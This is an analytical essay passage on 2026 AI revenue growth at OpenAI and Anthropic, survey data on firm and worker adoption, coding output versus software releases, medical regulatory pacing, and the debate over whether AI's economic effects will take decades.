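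Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* forecast a higher figure, $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The March 2026 scorecard called this the essay's clearest miss because the highest figure it had found was about $60 billion, but the forecast still had three months to run. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic together at around $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion by August. If growth was steady between those dates, the total was roughly $90 billion at the end of June, so the forecast was only a month or two early for the two companies combined. It was well off for a single company, since Anthropic had reportedly reached only $65 billion by the end of July.

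A forecast can also get total revenue right but misjudge where it comes from. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) worked out how OpenAI could earn $100 billion a year by mid-2027, as *AI 2027* required. About two-thirds would have to come from agents that do much of a worker's job, whose revenue would grow from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion in two years. FutureSearch didn't expect much growth from selling direct access to models. Yet most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers who pay for the tokens they use rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Agents may use many of those tokens, so FutureSearch could have been right that agents would bring in the revenue, even if it didn't foresee how companies would charge for them.

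The history of other companies was a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's revenue would grow. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found that no company had ever gone from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue in three years. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it will reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026 if it grows as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third. Annualized revenue reaches a given level sooner than a full year's revenue does, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between Anthropic and earlier companies.

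### Whether revenue growth is speeding up

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. In the spring, Todd pointed out that this apparent acceleration might come from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. It was unclear whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

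Third-quarter results suggest it won't. Anthropic grew by 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter, while OpenAI grew by nearly 50%. Together, the two companies grew from roughly $18.3 billion to $27 billion, a pace of about 4.7-fold a year, the same as in 2025. Their growth rates have converged because Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI sped up.

A single quarter is weak evidence of falling demand, especially because Anthropic seems to have been short of chips. It bought computing power under short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones, and Nolan reports that this was the main reason it returned to an operating loss. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

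You and Bye offer two readings of the boom. It may be a one-off, like the one that followed the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, but its growth slowed to threefold the year after. Coding agents became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025, and their growth may slow in the same way. Alternatively, AI may cross more such thresholds, perhaps with agents that can handle large projects or most office work, and each would bring a new surge.

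The right reading depends partly on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion, the spread of existing ones. A company can keep gaining users without improving its models, so rising revenue is weak evidence that capabilities are still improving. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding, and this approach is limited for the same reason. An AI company could separate the two causes by checking how much of its growth comes from existing customers who switch to a new model and spend more.

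Slower revenue growth would also be ambiguous. A company that believed its research loop was taking off might move chips from serving customers to research. Its revenue growth could then fall just as its research sped up.

Revenue is more useful for testing claims about the whole economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. If the market grew another 7.5-fold in a year, it would still be about 1% of the world economy. Customers may get much more value from AI than they pay for, but for AI to remake the economy by next summer, growth would have to be far faster than it has ever been.

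### How many firms and workers use AI

The share of firms that use AI has risen much more slowly than the money they spend on it. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled. Most of the extra revenue must have come from existing users who spent more, individuals, or customers abroad.

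Use varies a lot between firms:

| US businesses | Share using AI, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | 19.8% |
| At least 250 employees | 37% |
| Four or fewer employees | Under 20% |
| Information sector | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Retail | About 14% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The second figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI.

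These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about any business function, so part of the rise in a chart that joins the two series comes from the new question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that, before the change, the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in a year. That is fast for a business technology but far slower than the growth in AI revenue.

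Firms have forecast their own use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June matched those plans. The following winter, firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. In May, 19.8% were, slightly fewer than planned, though the six months were not quite over. Data up to August in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* still show roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI. Firms' plans don't point to a sudden jump, but firms can hardly plan to use AI systems that don't exist yet.

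Workers report more AI use than firms do. Allen cites a survey from November 2025 in which about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work. Firms that report using AI employ only about 32% of workers. Taken at face value, the surveys imply that at least 9% of workers use AI at firms that report no use, perhaps without telling their managers. Some of this gap may come from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked.

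None of these figures measures how much firms rely on AI. A business that used a chatbot for one email in two weeks counts the same as one that would have to close without its AI agents. It would be better to ask firms what they would give up rather than lose their AI, which is similar to how the Automated Coder is defined. The Census Bureau has begun asking about 15 business functions and about changes to training and workflow. The answers should measure reliance better than the overall share of firms using AI.

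Consumers can adopt a new product much faster. In October 2026, CNA reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. They didn't have to change a contract, retrain staff or ask a regulator. But 10 million is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and the figure comes from Meta itself. People who open an account also may never let the agent buy anything.

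### From more code to more software

Heavy use of AI doesn't always lead to more finished work. The best evidence comes from programming, because programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them, so the extra changes were apparently no more likely to break things.

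According to MIT Sloan's summary of a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release.

These findings are compatible. A proposed code change that nobody reverses may be sound but add little that customers would notice. Developers told to double their output also have a reason to split one large change into two. To release a product, a team also has to decide what to build, review the code, test the whole product and persuade people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, work piles up at the other stages.

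The extra coding might also bring benefits later. Teams may be working on larger products they haven't released yet, or making existing ones more reliable, which a count of releases would miss. But for now, a forecaster who used coding activity to estimate AI's economic effect would get a figure several times too high. The same applies to revenue from coding agents, since customers pay for the tokens whether or not anyone downloads the resulting software.

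### When institutions set the speed

In medicine, rules and trials often determine how soon anyone can use what AI produces. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

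The stages depend on the number of patients, not on dates, so they could pass quickly. The AI would reach the last stage in ten days at 50 patients a day, or in more than three months at five a day. The narrow scope is a tighter limit, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A more capable model would get a longer list only if someone proposed one and the state agreed. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, so officials there seem willing to approve wider use step by step.

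Drug trials are harder to speed up because, however quickly AI helps find a drug, doctors still have to give it to patients and wait to see how they respond. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, entered the last main stage of human testing on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030.

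AI could shorten this process somewhat by recruiting patients faster, doing the paperwork, or finding a drug so effective that a smaller or shorter trial would prove it. Regulators could also accept weaker evidence, as they sometimes do in emergencies. But if superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, a drug it designed the next day would probably still take years to reach most patients unless regulators relaxed their requirements. Anyone who claims that AI will cure common diseases within months of a takeoff should therefore say which parts of this process they expect to disappear.

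### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor generalize from delays like these. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because those effects will come only as fast as people and institutions can change. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so a normal technology in their sense can still have large effects.

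The argument divides what people call "AI progress" into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to get the full benefit. The first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. For example, factories gained little when their owners just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around many small motors, which took decades.

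Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they note a surge of interest in their essay after the release of GPT-5. They suspect that some of it came from people disappointed by the model, which they find strange because one product update should hardly change anyone's view of the long run. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank event give the expected timing of AI's transformative effects as "Over decades."

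One model's performance, whether weak or brilliant, is little evidence for or against the thesis, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are little evidence against it. A fair test has to use the later stages. The thesis would look doubtful if hospitals, banks or government departments reorganised most of their work around AI within two or three years and their output rose sharply. The Census surveys, the gap between coding and releases, and the wait for rentosertib all fit the thesis so far. The revenue figures fit it less well, because no earlier technology company grew this fast at this size. But Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so much of that growth comes from heavy use in a few places.

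Critics object to the word "normal" as well as to the timing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe they are understating AI's impact, but still rejects the label. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains. If machines replace brain power too, it isn't clear what people would turn to. This objection is about the size of AI's effects rather than their timing, so it would hold even if the change took thirty years.

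### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Those who expect faster change reply that AI can speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can read a firm's manuals, connect its old software to new tools and train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. An agent can also work through the screens and documents that employees already use, so a firm may have little to rebuild.

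How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs three years to adopt an AI system: 18 months to connect it to records and equipment, 12 months for approval and a trial, and six months to win over the staff. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 20, because the other steps still take 18. In a small software firm with no regulator, technical work might be nearly the whole delay, and AI could remove most of it. This argument therefore supports much faster adoption in some industries than in others.

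A more radical reply is that the deployment of superhuman systems may not depend on ordinary firms adopting them. An AI company could keep its best models to itself and use them to start its own businesses, designed around AI from the start. Established firms would then have to adapt or lose their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples would be a poor guide to this, because no earlier technology could run businesses that competed with firms that were slow to adopt it.

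The reply is persuasive for information products such as software, design or financial trading, but weaker where a business needs land, machines, licences or human volunteers. A drug company run by AI would face the same kind of clinical trial as Insilico, and a chip maker run by AI would still have to build a factory. The chip maker could choose a country with looser rules, if that country had the equipment and power supply.

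Official data show little sign yet of firms run mainly by AI. Such firms would probably start with very few employees, and the smallest US firms are the least likely to use AI. But most tiny firms are ordinary shops and trades, so a few dozen run mainly by AI would hardly change the average rate of AI use among them. Their share of an industry's sales would be more informative than their number.
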